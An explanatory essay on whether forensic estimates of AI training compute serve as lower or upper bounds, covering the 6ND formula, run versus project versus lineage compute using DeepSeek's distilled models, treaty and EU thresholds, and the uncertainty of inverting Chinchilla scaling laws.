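# Whether forensic estimates of AI training compute are lower bounds, upper bounds or neither

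## What a forensic compute estimate is, and when it is a bound

A forensic compute estimate is an analyst's estimate of how much arithmetic went into training an AI model, inferred from the finished model instead of the developer's records. An inspector needs one when they have a copy of the model, a law or treaty limits training compute, and the developer's records are missing or open to doubt.

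Regulators set thresholds on training compute partly because it can be counted. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends using training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, since the two have tended to rise together and a developer can calculate the figure before releasing the model. It adds that the link has weakened because developers now get some of a model's capabilities from techniques outside the main training run. The EU's AI Act nonetheless presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations.

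Developers normally calculate training compute from their own logs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to do this. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved, or can estimate compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Some proposals would give inspectors better records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that developers keep a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and intermediate copies of the model, for inspectors to check against traces on the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that attach a receipt to every intermediate result, so that an inspector could add up the operations back to the model's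 random starting point.

A model trained in secret has no such paperwork. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) splits verification into checking the computing that parties declare and ruling out computing they do not declare, and the second task may fail. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that searchers could not rule out a deliberately hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the yardstick. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in under two and a half days.

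### Counting the operations

A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts the next token in one passage after another, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The average error is called the loss, which researchers measure in nats (a unit of information based on the natural logarithm). They measure training compute in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications.

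For a large model of the standard transformer type, a short formula gives the total approximately:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the factor of six. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass then computes how each parameter should change. For each layer, it computes one set of gradients for the weights and another for the layer's inputs. Each set takes about two operations per parameter, as the forward pass does, so the backward pass adds about four.

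The European Commission's annex gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The factor of 6 is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8. One reason for the spread is attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in its passage. The compute it needs grows with the length of the passage, and the parameter count does not reflect this. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses a formula that adds a term for attention. In a network of common proportions whose layers are 4,096 numbers wide, that term raises the factor from 6 to about 7 for passages of 4,096 tokens, and to about 8 for passages of 8,192 tokens.

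In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so most of the parameters are idle at any moment. The model report *Thomson* (2026) notes that N in the formula then means the number of parameters active for each token. An inspector who counted every parameter in the file would overestimate the training compute.

### N is in the file, D is not

Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, N, but the number of training tokens can't be read from the weights in the same way. Without it, a model's size is a poor guide to its training compute. The Commission's annex also lists a model with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training it took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, some 1.7 times as much as the 3.8-billion-parameter model, which is more than six times its size.

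Researchers have recovered some facts about training data from weights, but not the total amount of data used to train a language model. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) comes closest. It estimates how many images were used to adapt an image generator with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. This is very different from the full training of a language model. *WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions of subject areas in the training data of two small language models, but the total can't be calculated from these proportions. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) selects substitute data that can nearly reproduce a fine-tuned model's performance, and says nobody knows how much the weights of open models reveal about the original data.

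Even a reliable count of the distinct tokens in the training set would understate D, because D counts a token each time it is repeated. One model in the Commission's annex has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. An analyst who knew about the 61 billion tokens but not the repetition would calculate 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while the Commission's figure is about 1.5 × 10²³.

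So the inspector usually measures how good the model is, then runs a scaling law (a fitted formula linking loss to N and D) in reverse to estimate how much compute a model that good normally takes. Analysts already do something like this for models whose developers publish little. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a figure of roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, which combines an inference from benchmark scores with details of the hardware. The figure is not purely forensic because it uses hardware details, but an inspector would need the same kind of inference from benchmark scores.

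### Point estimates, lower bounds and upper bounds

The Gemini figure is a point estimate, a single best guess that may be too high or too low. Given stated assumptions, the true compute cannot be below a lower bound or above an upper bound.

The 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in the repetition example is a very poor point estimate but a valid lower bound, provided that the model saw each token at least once and the factor of six is not too high. *Thomson* gives an example of an upper bound, although it relies on the developer's own records. The developer estimates 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for its larger model. That figure depends on chip utilisation, and is about 2.2 times what an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent would have given. The report therefore also gives the total for chips running at peak speed throughout, 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If the chip counts and hours are right, the logged training cannot have used more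 than this, so it falls far below the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold whatever the utilisation was.

An inspector needs a lower bound above the limit to prove that a developer broke it, and an upper bound below the limit to prove that the developer complied. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and the best estimate for a model is 2 × 10²⁴, with a possible error of a factor of three either way. The true figure then lies between about 6.7 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²⁴, so the developer may have complied even though the best estimate is double the limit. A lower bound of 1.2 × 10²⁴ would prove a violation even if the inspector had no idea how much higher the true figure was.

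*Hugging Carbon* calls its factor of six "conservative", but whether a value is cautious depends on the purpose of the estimate, as it does for every other input. An inspector who wants to prove a violation should take the low end of the range, and one who wants to certify compliance should take the high end. For the 3.8-billion-parameter model, a factor of 5 gives 6.3 × 10²² FLOP and a factor of 8 gives 1.0 × 10²³.

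The two proofs also require different knowledge. A lower bound must hold even if the developer made the model with as little compute as possible, while an upper bound must hold even if the developer was as wasteful as possible. The upper bound is harder to prove because a developer can use a great deal of compute without improving the model at all.

How much error is tolerable depends on how close the model is to the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent from developers who have all their own records. A developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be at 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold. Shavit's inspection scheme allows a wider margin. It guarantees, with high probability, the detection of runs at least twice the size of the limit, and he argues that a smaller excess may matter little. Estimates inferred from a model's performance have larger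 errors than either of these margins, and three common practices bias them in known directions.

Overtraining means training a model on more tokens than would give the lowest loss for the compute spent. Developers do it to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. If a model was overtrained, an estimate of the least compute that could reach its observed performance will be below the true figure, so the estimate is still valid as a lower bound but not as an upper bound.

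Distillation means training a student model on the outputs, or the output probabilities, of a teacher model. The student can perform better than its own training run would normally allow, so an analyst who estimates compute from its performance may overestimate it, which could lead to a false accusation.

A warm start means beginning from the weights of an existing model instead of random values. The new run may be small, but the finished model also has abilities gained from the earlier training, so an estimate based on its performance will tend to be too high for the new run. Whether the earlier compute should count depends on whether "training compute" means the last run alone, the whole project or everything the model inherits.

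### The limits in treaty proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full draft treaty that shows what an inspector might have to prove. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligent AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards such AI as a threat to human survival.

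The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run before training starts. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, meaning any run that continues from an already trained model, even if that model predates the treaty.

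Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, though they give reasons for each. They set the prohibition threshold slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms. The monitoring threshold is about what 16 H100s can compute in a week. That is the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities, so a hobbyist would not cross the threshold by accident. The same 16 chips would need around two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also caps post-training because 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many with openly released weights, and a treaty can forbid large modifications to these models even though it cannot recall them.

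This means an inspector must do more than compare one number with one limit. A run of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, the size *Thomson* reports, would be lawful with approval if it started from random values, but unlawful if it continued from an existing model. A lower bound above 10²⁴ FLOP on the total compute behind a model would not by itself prove a breach, because most of that compute might have been used to train an older, lawful model.

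Other proposals set different thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that only four set thresholds, while the rest deal with verification methods. The four with thresholds are by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023).

| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Compute cap on post-training |
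|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | none (licence for changes that increase capability) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | none |

The thresholds for prohibition differ by a factor of a thousand, as do those for licensing or monitoring, so how accurate a forensic estimate must be depends on which limit applies. Suppose an inspector estimated that a newly discovered model was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the figure for Gemini Ultra, but could defend the estimate only to within a factor of ten. The true value would then lie between 5 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This would prove a violation if the prohibition began at 10²⁴ FLOP, and compliance if it began at 10²⁷. If it began at 10²⁵, the inspector could not tell whether the developer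 had exceeded it.

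## Which training compute is being estimated

An inspector who reports that a model took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train must also say what counts as training it. Developers often start from older weights, use other models to write the training text, and try out versions they later discard. Including or excluding the compute used for these steps can change the estimate several thousandfold, far more than any error in the factor of six.

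*Run compute* is the number of operations in the training run that produced the inspected model, excluding anything the model inherited. *Project compute* is all the compute the developer used for the model, including failed runs, experiments and data generation. *Lineage compute* is the run compute plus the compute used to produce the earlier weights, teacher models and synthetic data (text generated by other models) that the model draws on, whoever paid for it.

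Run compute is part of both project compute and lineage compute, so a lower bound on run compute is also a lower bound on the other two. A lower bound on either of those, however, may exceed run compute. Project and lineage compute overlap, but neither contains the other. Failed runs count only toward the project, because nothing from them reached the finished weights. If the developer started from a base model downloaded from another company, the compute used to train that model is part of the lineage but not the project. An upper bound on lineage compute, even a sound one, therefore may not limit how much compute the developer used.

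### One model counted three ways

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in January 2025, and its makers have published most of the inputs needed to estimate its training compute. DeepSeek started with Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had released openly, and trained it further on worked solutions, mostly generated by an intermediate version of DeepSeek's own much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

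DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 804,745 training samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. For a model with 14 billion parameters, 6ND gives 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for two passes and 1.1 × 10²¹ for three. This assumes that Qwen's tokenizer produces about as many tokens as DeepSeek counted. The samples are long enough for attention to add noticeably to the compute, but even a factor of 8 instead of 6 would raise the higher figure only to 1.4 × 10²¹.

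Pretraining the base model, the long first stage in which it learned to predict general text, took far more compute. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's Qwen team assembled 18 trillion tokens for this stage. If the 14-billion-parameter model saw all of them once, its pretraining took 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This assumption matters a little, because the team has not always trained every model size on the same number of tokens. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives about 7 trillion tokens for most of the previous generation but 12 trillion for the smallest model. Based on the 18-trillion figure, DeepSeek's run added less than 0.1 per cent to the compute already used to train the model.

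DeepSeek built the teacher model, R1, from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pretraining the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only the active parameters.

DeepSeek turned V3-Base into R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek reports chip-hours for this stage instead of operations. Training R1-Zero, an earlier model whose answers helped to start R1's training, took 101,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Training R1 took 41,000 and creating training samples took 5,000.

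The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 H800-hours of training per trillion tokens. A trillion tokens takes 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP at 37 billion active parameters, so each chip performed about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At that rate, the 147,000 hours for R1 come to roughly 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, since chips usually perform fewer operations per second when a model is generating text than when it is pretraining. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 hours, under 4 per cent of the 2.7 million that pretraining its base model would have taken at the reported rate. This suggests a much smaller share of compute than writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated, which was a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute.

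The same conversion gives an upper bound of about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for generating the samples. A rough lower bound is about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, because R1's predecessor had to make at least one forward pass for each of the 4.1 billion reasoning tokens that DeepSeek kept. DeepSeek generated several answers to each problem and discarded the wrong ones, so the true figure is higher than this lower bound. Generating the samples may well have taken more compute than training the student on them.

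| Computation | Who paid | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation run, two to three passes | DeepSeek | 7.2 × 10²⁰ to 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Creating the samples | DeepSeek | 3 × 10²⁰ to 6 × 10²¹ |
| Training R1-Zero and R1 | DeepSeek | up to 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

The run compute is therefore about 10²¹ FLOP, and the lineage compute is about 5 × 10²⁴, roughly five thousand times as much. (The lineage figure is slightly generous. Some of R1's training came after DeepSeek had collected the samples, so the student learned nothing from it, but DeepSeek does not say how much.)

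Project compute depends on where the project began. DeepSeek supplied all the compute in the table except that used to train Qwen2.5-14B. If the project included building the teacher, R1, the total is at least 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If R1 was a separate product that DeepSeek would have built anyway, the project consisted of generating the samples and the distillation run, and the known part comes to less than 10²² FLOP. Both figures leave out trial runs, including DeepSeek's first tests of its methods on a model with 30 billion parameters, for which it does not give the hours.

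Suppose an inspector knows none of this, tests the model, and concludes that a model this good normally takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That estimate is about 2,000 times the run compute but two-fifths of the lineage compute. It is somewhat below the project compute if that includes the teacher, and hundreds of times above it otherwise.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring begins at 10²² FLOP, post-training is capped at 10²³, and training is prohibited above 10²⁴. The last run, at 10²¹ FLOP, is below all three thresholds, but the inspector's figure of 2 × 10²⁴ is double the level at which training is prohibited. If the inspector mistook that figure for the size of the last run, they would wrongly accuse DeepSeek of violating the treaty.

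### How far back a lineage goes

The figure of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP covers the student's base model and its teacher, but not the other models used to make them. Alibaba used Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a previous-generation model, to write some of Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Pretraining a 72-billion-parameter model on 7 trillion tokens takes 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total for the lineage to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The lineage extends further back, because Alibaba also used earlier Qwen models to write some of Qwen2's data.

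DeepSeek says that it trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base may have learned indirectly from those models, though nobody can quantify their contribution.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a rule for where to stop counting. He defines a "compute causal graph" as the set of all computations whose results, had they been different, could have changed the model's output. An accountant would trace the graph back through any data that an AI model wrote, and stop wherever a person had significantly changed it. When in doubt, the accountant should assume that an earlier computation had an effect. This rule would include R1's solutions but stop at an essay that someone wrote with a little help from a chatbot. It is less helpful for a web page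 that someone pasted together from a chatbot's answers, because Aguirre does not say how much change is significant.

### What existing rules count

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold on cumulative training compute, and an annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines covers what that includes. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the developer must count compute that contributes to updating the model's parameters, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training, usually for a narrower purpose). Under the interpretation on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the total for a distilled model also includes the compute used to create the original model.

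A different test applies to a company that modifies someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company often won't know the original figure, and the guidelines set fixed thresholds for those cases, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

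R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is both a modified version of Qwen2.5-14B and a distillation of R1. The further training would have had to use about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to make DeepSeek a provider, but it used several hundred times less. Counting the compute used to train R1 adds at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is far above 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the European Commission considers a model that generates language to be general-purpose, but below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for high-impact capabilities.

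Teacher models get less attention in American rules. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but the definition doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. The writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind point out that President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, also left out synthetic data.

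They say that distillation involves three amounts of compute (training the teacher, generating its outputs and training the student) and that most policies count only the student's. For synthetic data, they cite Microsoft's phi-4, a case they call relatively extreme, where generating the data took compute equal to about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The compute used to generate such data is also hard to count in practice, because a developer may generate far more text than it finally trains on and may have no record of the compute used for the part it kept.

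The sharpest disagreement over counting failed and discarded work is between the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and its academic critics. The Forum's *Issue Brief*, written on behalf of large AI developers, recommends leaving out discarded versions of a model because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. It also leaves out recomputation. Developers often delete intermediate results to save memory during training and calculate them again when needed, which takes extra time but does not make the model more capable.

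Recomputation can add a third to training compute, because repeating the whole forward pass raises the factor from 6 to 8. A developer who did this and reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the Forum's rule would have performed 1.07 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold. An inspector who has only the weights can't tell whether the developer recomputed anything, but one who reads meters on the chips would count any recomputation automatically.

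*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that the Forum's exclusions would let developers hide much of their work from regulators. The first of its seven principles is to count everything the developer spends on a project, including multiplications by zero, abandoned branches, data preparation and training teacher models. The main exemptions are for open resources that other people made and for work done only to reduce risks to society. The second exemption might cover the safety model that DeepSeek trained on 106,000 labelled prompts to steer R1 away from harmful answers, provided the work did not also make R1 more capable. The remaining principles concern estimates, itemised reports, separate thresholds for money and compute, and regular updates.

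Casper and colleagues use the finished chat version of DeepSeek-V3 as an example of misleading accounts. DeepSeek reported that it cost less than $6 million, but this left out the cost of R1, which had served as a teacher. Casper and colleagues conclude that the true cost was much greater. *DeepSeek-R1* now puts R1's cost at $294,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour, so adding the teacher would have raised the total by only about 5 per cent, not counting trial runs. This weakens the example, but another developer could still use most of its training compute on the teacher and report only the student's.

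The example also shows that two models can each contribute to the other's training. R1 started from V3-Base, and the chat version of V3 then learned from R1. An analyst who added R1's total to V3's would count the pretraining of V3-Base twice. To avoid this, the analyst needs to list the separate computations and count each one once.

Researchers who collect figures on many models must also choose which compute to count. Epoch AI includes the pretraining of any base model in a model's total and records fine-tuning in a separate column, according to *Estimation*, the guide to its public database of AI models. Epoch leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data.

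The table applies each rule to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using the figures above.

| Rule | Discarded runs | Synthetic data | Teacher | Another developer's open base model | Total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | apparently not | yes | yes | unclear | 3.5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁴ |
| SB 53 | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | yes | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Frontier Model Forum | no | not mentioned | not mentioned | yes | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
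| Epoch AI database | not mentioned | no | no | yes | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Casper and colleagues | yes | yes | yes, unless open and made by others | no | at least 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Aguirre | no, if people rejected them | yes | yes | yes | at least 5 × 10²⁴ |

Aguirre leaves out discarded runs, provided that a person decided which version to keep. If a program trained a hundred versions and automatically kept the best, the results of the other ninety-nine would have affected the choice, so his causal graph would seem to include those runs.

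### Whether to count open models

Casper and colleagues would leave Alibaba's 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP out of DeepSeek's total, and Aguirre would include it. Casper and colleagues leave out open models made by others partly because outsiders often can't find out how much compute went into them. They also argue that because anyone can download these models and get their capabilities with no effort, the regulator should look at what the developer added.

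Aguirre wants a hard cap on training compute to stop AI models from becoming too powerful. Who paid for the earlier training doesn't matter for that purpose, because a model that learned from a powerful teacher has the same abilities whether its developer built, rented or downloaded the teacher.

Because of the exemption for open models, two companies could end up with identical weights but very different compute totals. Suppose an unrelated company had downloaded R1 and Qwen2.5-14B, generated the same samples and carried out the same distillation run. Under the rules of Casper and colleagues, its total would be less than 10²² FLOP, while DeepSeek's is at least 3.5 × 10²⁴. No test of the weights could show which total was the right one.

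Developers could also take turns building on the latest open model, each adding a run just below the threshold, and none would exceed the limit however capable the models became. To close part of this gap, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count a resource if the same developer released it openly within, say, six months before work on the new model began, and that they treat formal partners as one developer. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so V3's pretraining compute would still count towards a model DeepSeek released the following month. Casper and colleagues also accept that regulators may want a special rule for open models already past a threshold, since modest further training can change what such a model can do. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a rule of this kind, a separate cap on post-training.

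Aguirre's approach avoids that gap but can put people over a limit when they have done very little training themselves. Someone who fine-tuned V3-Base for an afternoon would have a model with more than 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP behind it. That total is within his own limit of 10²⁷, but under a limit of 10²⁴, everyone who fine-tuned the model would be in violation. His approach also requires records that Casper and colleagues consider impossible to get. On balance, lineage compute is the better quantity for judging how capable a model might be, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the model's latest developer broke a rule.

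### Dividing a teacher's cost among its students

DeepSeek used the same samples to train six students, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Training the teacher and generating the samples took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and there are at least three ways to assign that compute to the students.

One option is to count all of the teacher's training compute toward every student, as Aguirre's definition implies. The total across the six students would then be 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times what DeepSeek used to train the teacher. This does no harm if the law sets a limit for each model, because nobody needs to add the six figures.

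Dividing the amount equally among the students avoids the double counting and would give each about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. But a developer could then reduce the figure for a dangerous model by training more students that nobody wanted. With 35 students, each share would fall below 10²³ FLOP. And since R1 is open, outsiders can go on training students from it for years. Each new student would reduce the compute assigned to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, even though that model had not changed.

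An estimator could also attribute to the students only the part of the teacher's compute that was used to generate their samples. That is at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for all six students combined. This division is fair if the developer would have built the teacher anyway, but any developer can claim that it would have.

The right choice depends on the inspector's purpose. An inspector judging whether a student may be too capable should count all of the teacher's training compute towards that student, because each student can benefit from all of it. An inspector checking whether a country's declared chips could have done all the training behind its known models should count the teacher only once, however many students it had. Counting R1 in full for each of the six students would add 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training that never took place, and the inspector might start looking for an undeclared data centre.

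## Estimating compute from model size and performance

An inspector who has the weights but no training records can estimate run compute in two ways. The first uses a scaling law to work out how many tokens a model of that size needs to reach its measured loss. The second compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known. In their simple forms, both methods assume that the developer trained the model from random initial weights and without a teacher model.

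### Running a scaling law backwards

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their findings. With the rounded coefficients they published, it reads:

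L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

These coefficients reflect 2022 training methods and data, so the example below shows how the method works but is not a usable estimate for a model built today.

Suppose an inspector counts 8 billion parameters in the file and measures a loss of 1.9485 nats. The size term is 406.4/(8 × 10⁹)^0.34, or 0.1745. Subtracting that and the constant 1.69 from the measured loss leaves 0.0840 nats for the training term. The inspector then solves for the number of tokens:

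D = (410.7/0.0840)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹³

That is 15 trillion tokens, for which 6ND gives about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The subtraction is the weak point because any error in the measured loss carries over to the small remainder. An error of 0.02 nats is only 1 per cent of the loss but 24 per cent of the remainder. Solving for D then raises the error to the power of 1/0.28, or about 3.6. If the true loss is 0.02 nats higher than the inspector measured, the answer falls to 7 trillion tokens and 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If it is 0.02 nats lower, the answer rises to about 40 trillion tokens and 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly six times as much. The remainder shrinks as training gets longer, so the method is least precise for heavily overtrained models.

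Developers have trained models of this size on very different amounts of data. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists 15 trillion training tokens for a Llama model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The first took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and the second 1.7 × 10²⁴. If both developers had used the 2022 recipe, the law implies that the two models' losses would differ by 0.018 nats. An inspector who could measure loss to within 0.02 nats could not reliably tell which model had taken more than twice as much compute to train as the other.

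### The 2024 refit

The 2022 coefficients are also partly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the points in a published chart and refitted the same formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and that the published coefficients were rounded too much.

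Rounding alone changes the estimate in the example. The unrounded exponent for D is 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the training term by about 16 per cent at 15 trillion tokens. An inspector using all the unrounded 2022 coefficients would get 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP from a loss of 1.9485, about a fifth less than before.

The refitted law is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these coefficients, the example has no solution. A model with 8 billion parameters would have a loss of 1.9905 even with unlimited data, so it could never reach 1.9485. An inspector who got this result for a real model would have no compute estimate, and would conclude that the developer had a better recipe than the reference, that the test text was easier than the text used to fit the scaling law, or that the law was wrong at this scale.

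A fair comparison of the two laws uses the loss each predicts for the same model, one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The refit predicts a loss of 2.022 nats. The table shows what happens when the inspector's measurement is 0.02 nats too high or too low.

| Measured loss | Tokens, 2022 law | FLOP, 2022 law | Tokens, refit | FLOP, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 too high | 7.0 trillion | 3.4 × 10²³ | 3.9 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ |
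| Exact | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| 0.02 too low | 40 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 233 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Under the refit, the highest estimate is almost 60 times the lowest. The benefit of more data shrinks faster in the refitted law, so the loss term for training data is only 0.032 nats at 15 trillion tokens, and an error of 0.02 nats is more than half of that.

The refit describes the 2022 experiments better. It fits the recovered data much more closely, and it implies that the best use of a compute budget is around 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used. Epoch AI, where Besiroglu and colleagues worked, warned that many results based on the old coefficients might need revision, including some of its own. But the refit is still uncertain, because the standard error for its constant term alone is 0.03 nats,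 more than the measurement error in the example. The errors in the five coefficients are not independent, however, and may partly cancel.

### Extrapolating beyond the experiments

Both versions of the law are based on small training runs. When Hoffmann and colleagues fixed compute and varied model size, their largest budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The example's compute is 240 times that, and its 15 trillion tokens are 30 times as many as in the study's longest run.

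Several curves can fit the small runs about equally well but diverge at larger compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested this in *Ambiguous Fits* on four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data. For each set, they ran the standard fitting procedure, then searched for other coefficients that matched the runs at least as well as the ones it returned. They extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the set. Depending on the set, the most pessimistic curve required between 14 and 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss. A best estimate midway between those two curves on a logarithmic scale could be wrong by a factor of 4 to 12 in either direction, even with a perfect measurement of the loss.

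Some of that spread comes from poor fitting, which an analyst can fix. On all four sets, the standard procedure missed the best possible fit, with an error 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. But better fitting does not always remove the spread. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both provably within 1 per cent of the best fit, yet implied amounts of compute that differed by a factor of 75. Their comparisons also assume 20 tokens per parameter, while the model in the example has nearly 1,900, so their factors do not carry over to it directly. An inspector could still use their method to compute the range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits, and report that range instead of relying on a single curve.

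### Measuring the right loss

Loss depends on the text as well as the model. Legal boilerplate is easier to predict than poetry, so an inspector must measure the loss on the same kind of text that the makers of the scaling law used. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same formula to training runs on C4, a public collection of web pages, and gets different coefficients. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, they give a loss of 2.070 nats. If an inspector measured 2.070 on C4 and put it into the 2022 law, which Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to another collection, the result would be 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, about a twenty-fifth of the compute assumed. (The mismatch in text may not explain all of this, because the 2022 fit has faults of its own.)

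Tokenizers cause a similar problem. The law uses loss per token, and longer tokens each contain more text to predict. If a model's tokens are a tenth longer on average, its loss per token will be about a tenth higher for the same quality of prediction. In the example, that adds 0.19 nats, almost ten times the error considered above. The inspector can correct for this by converting the loss to nats per character, and then to nats per token of the reference tokenizer.

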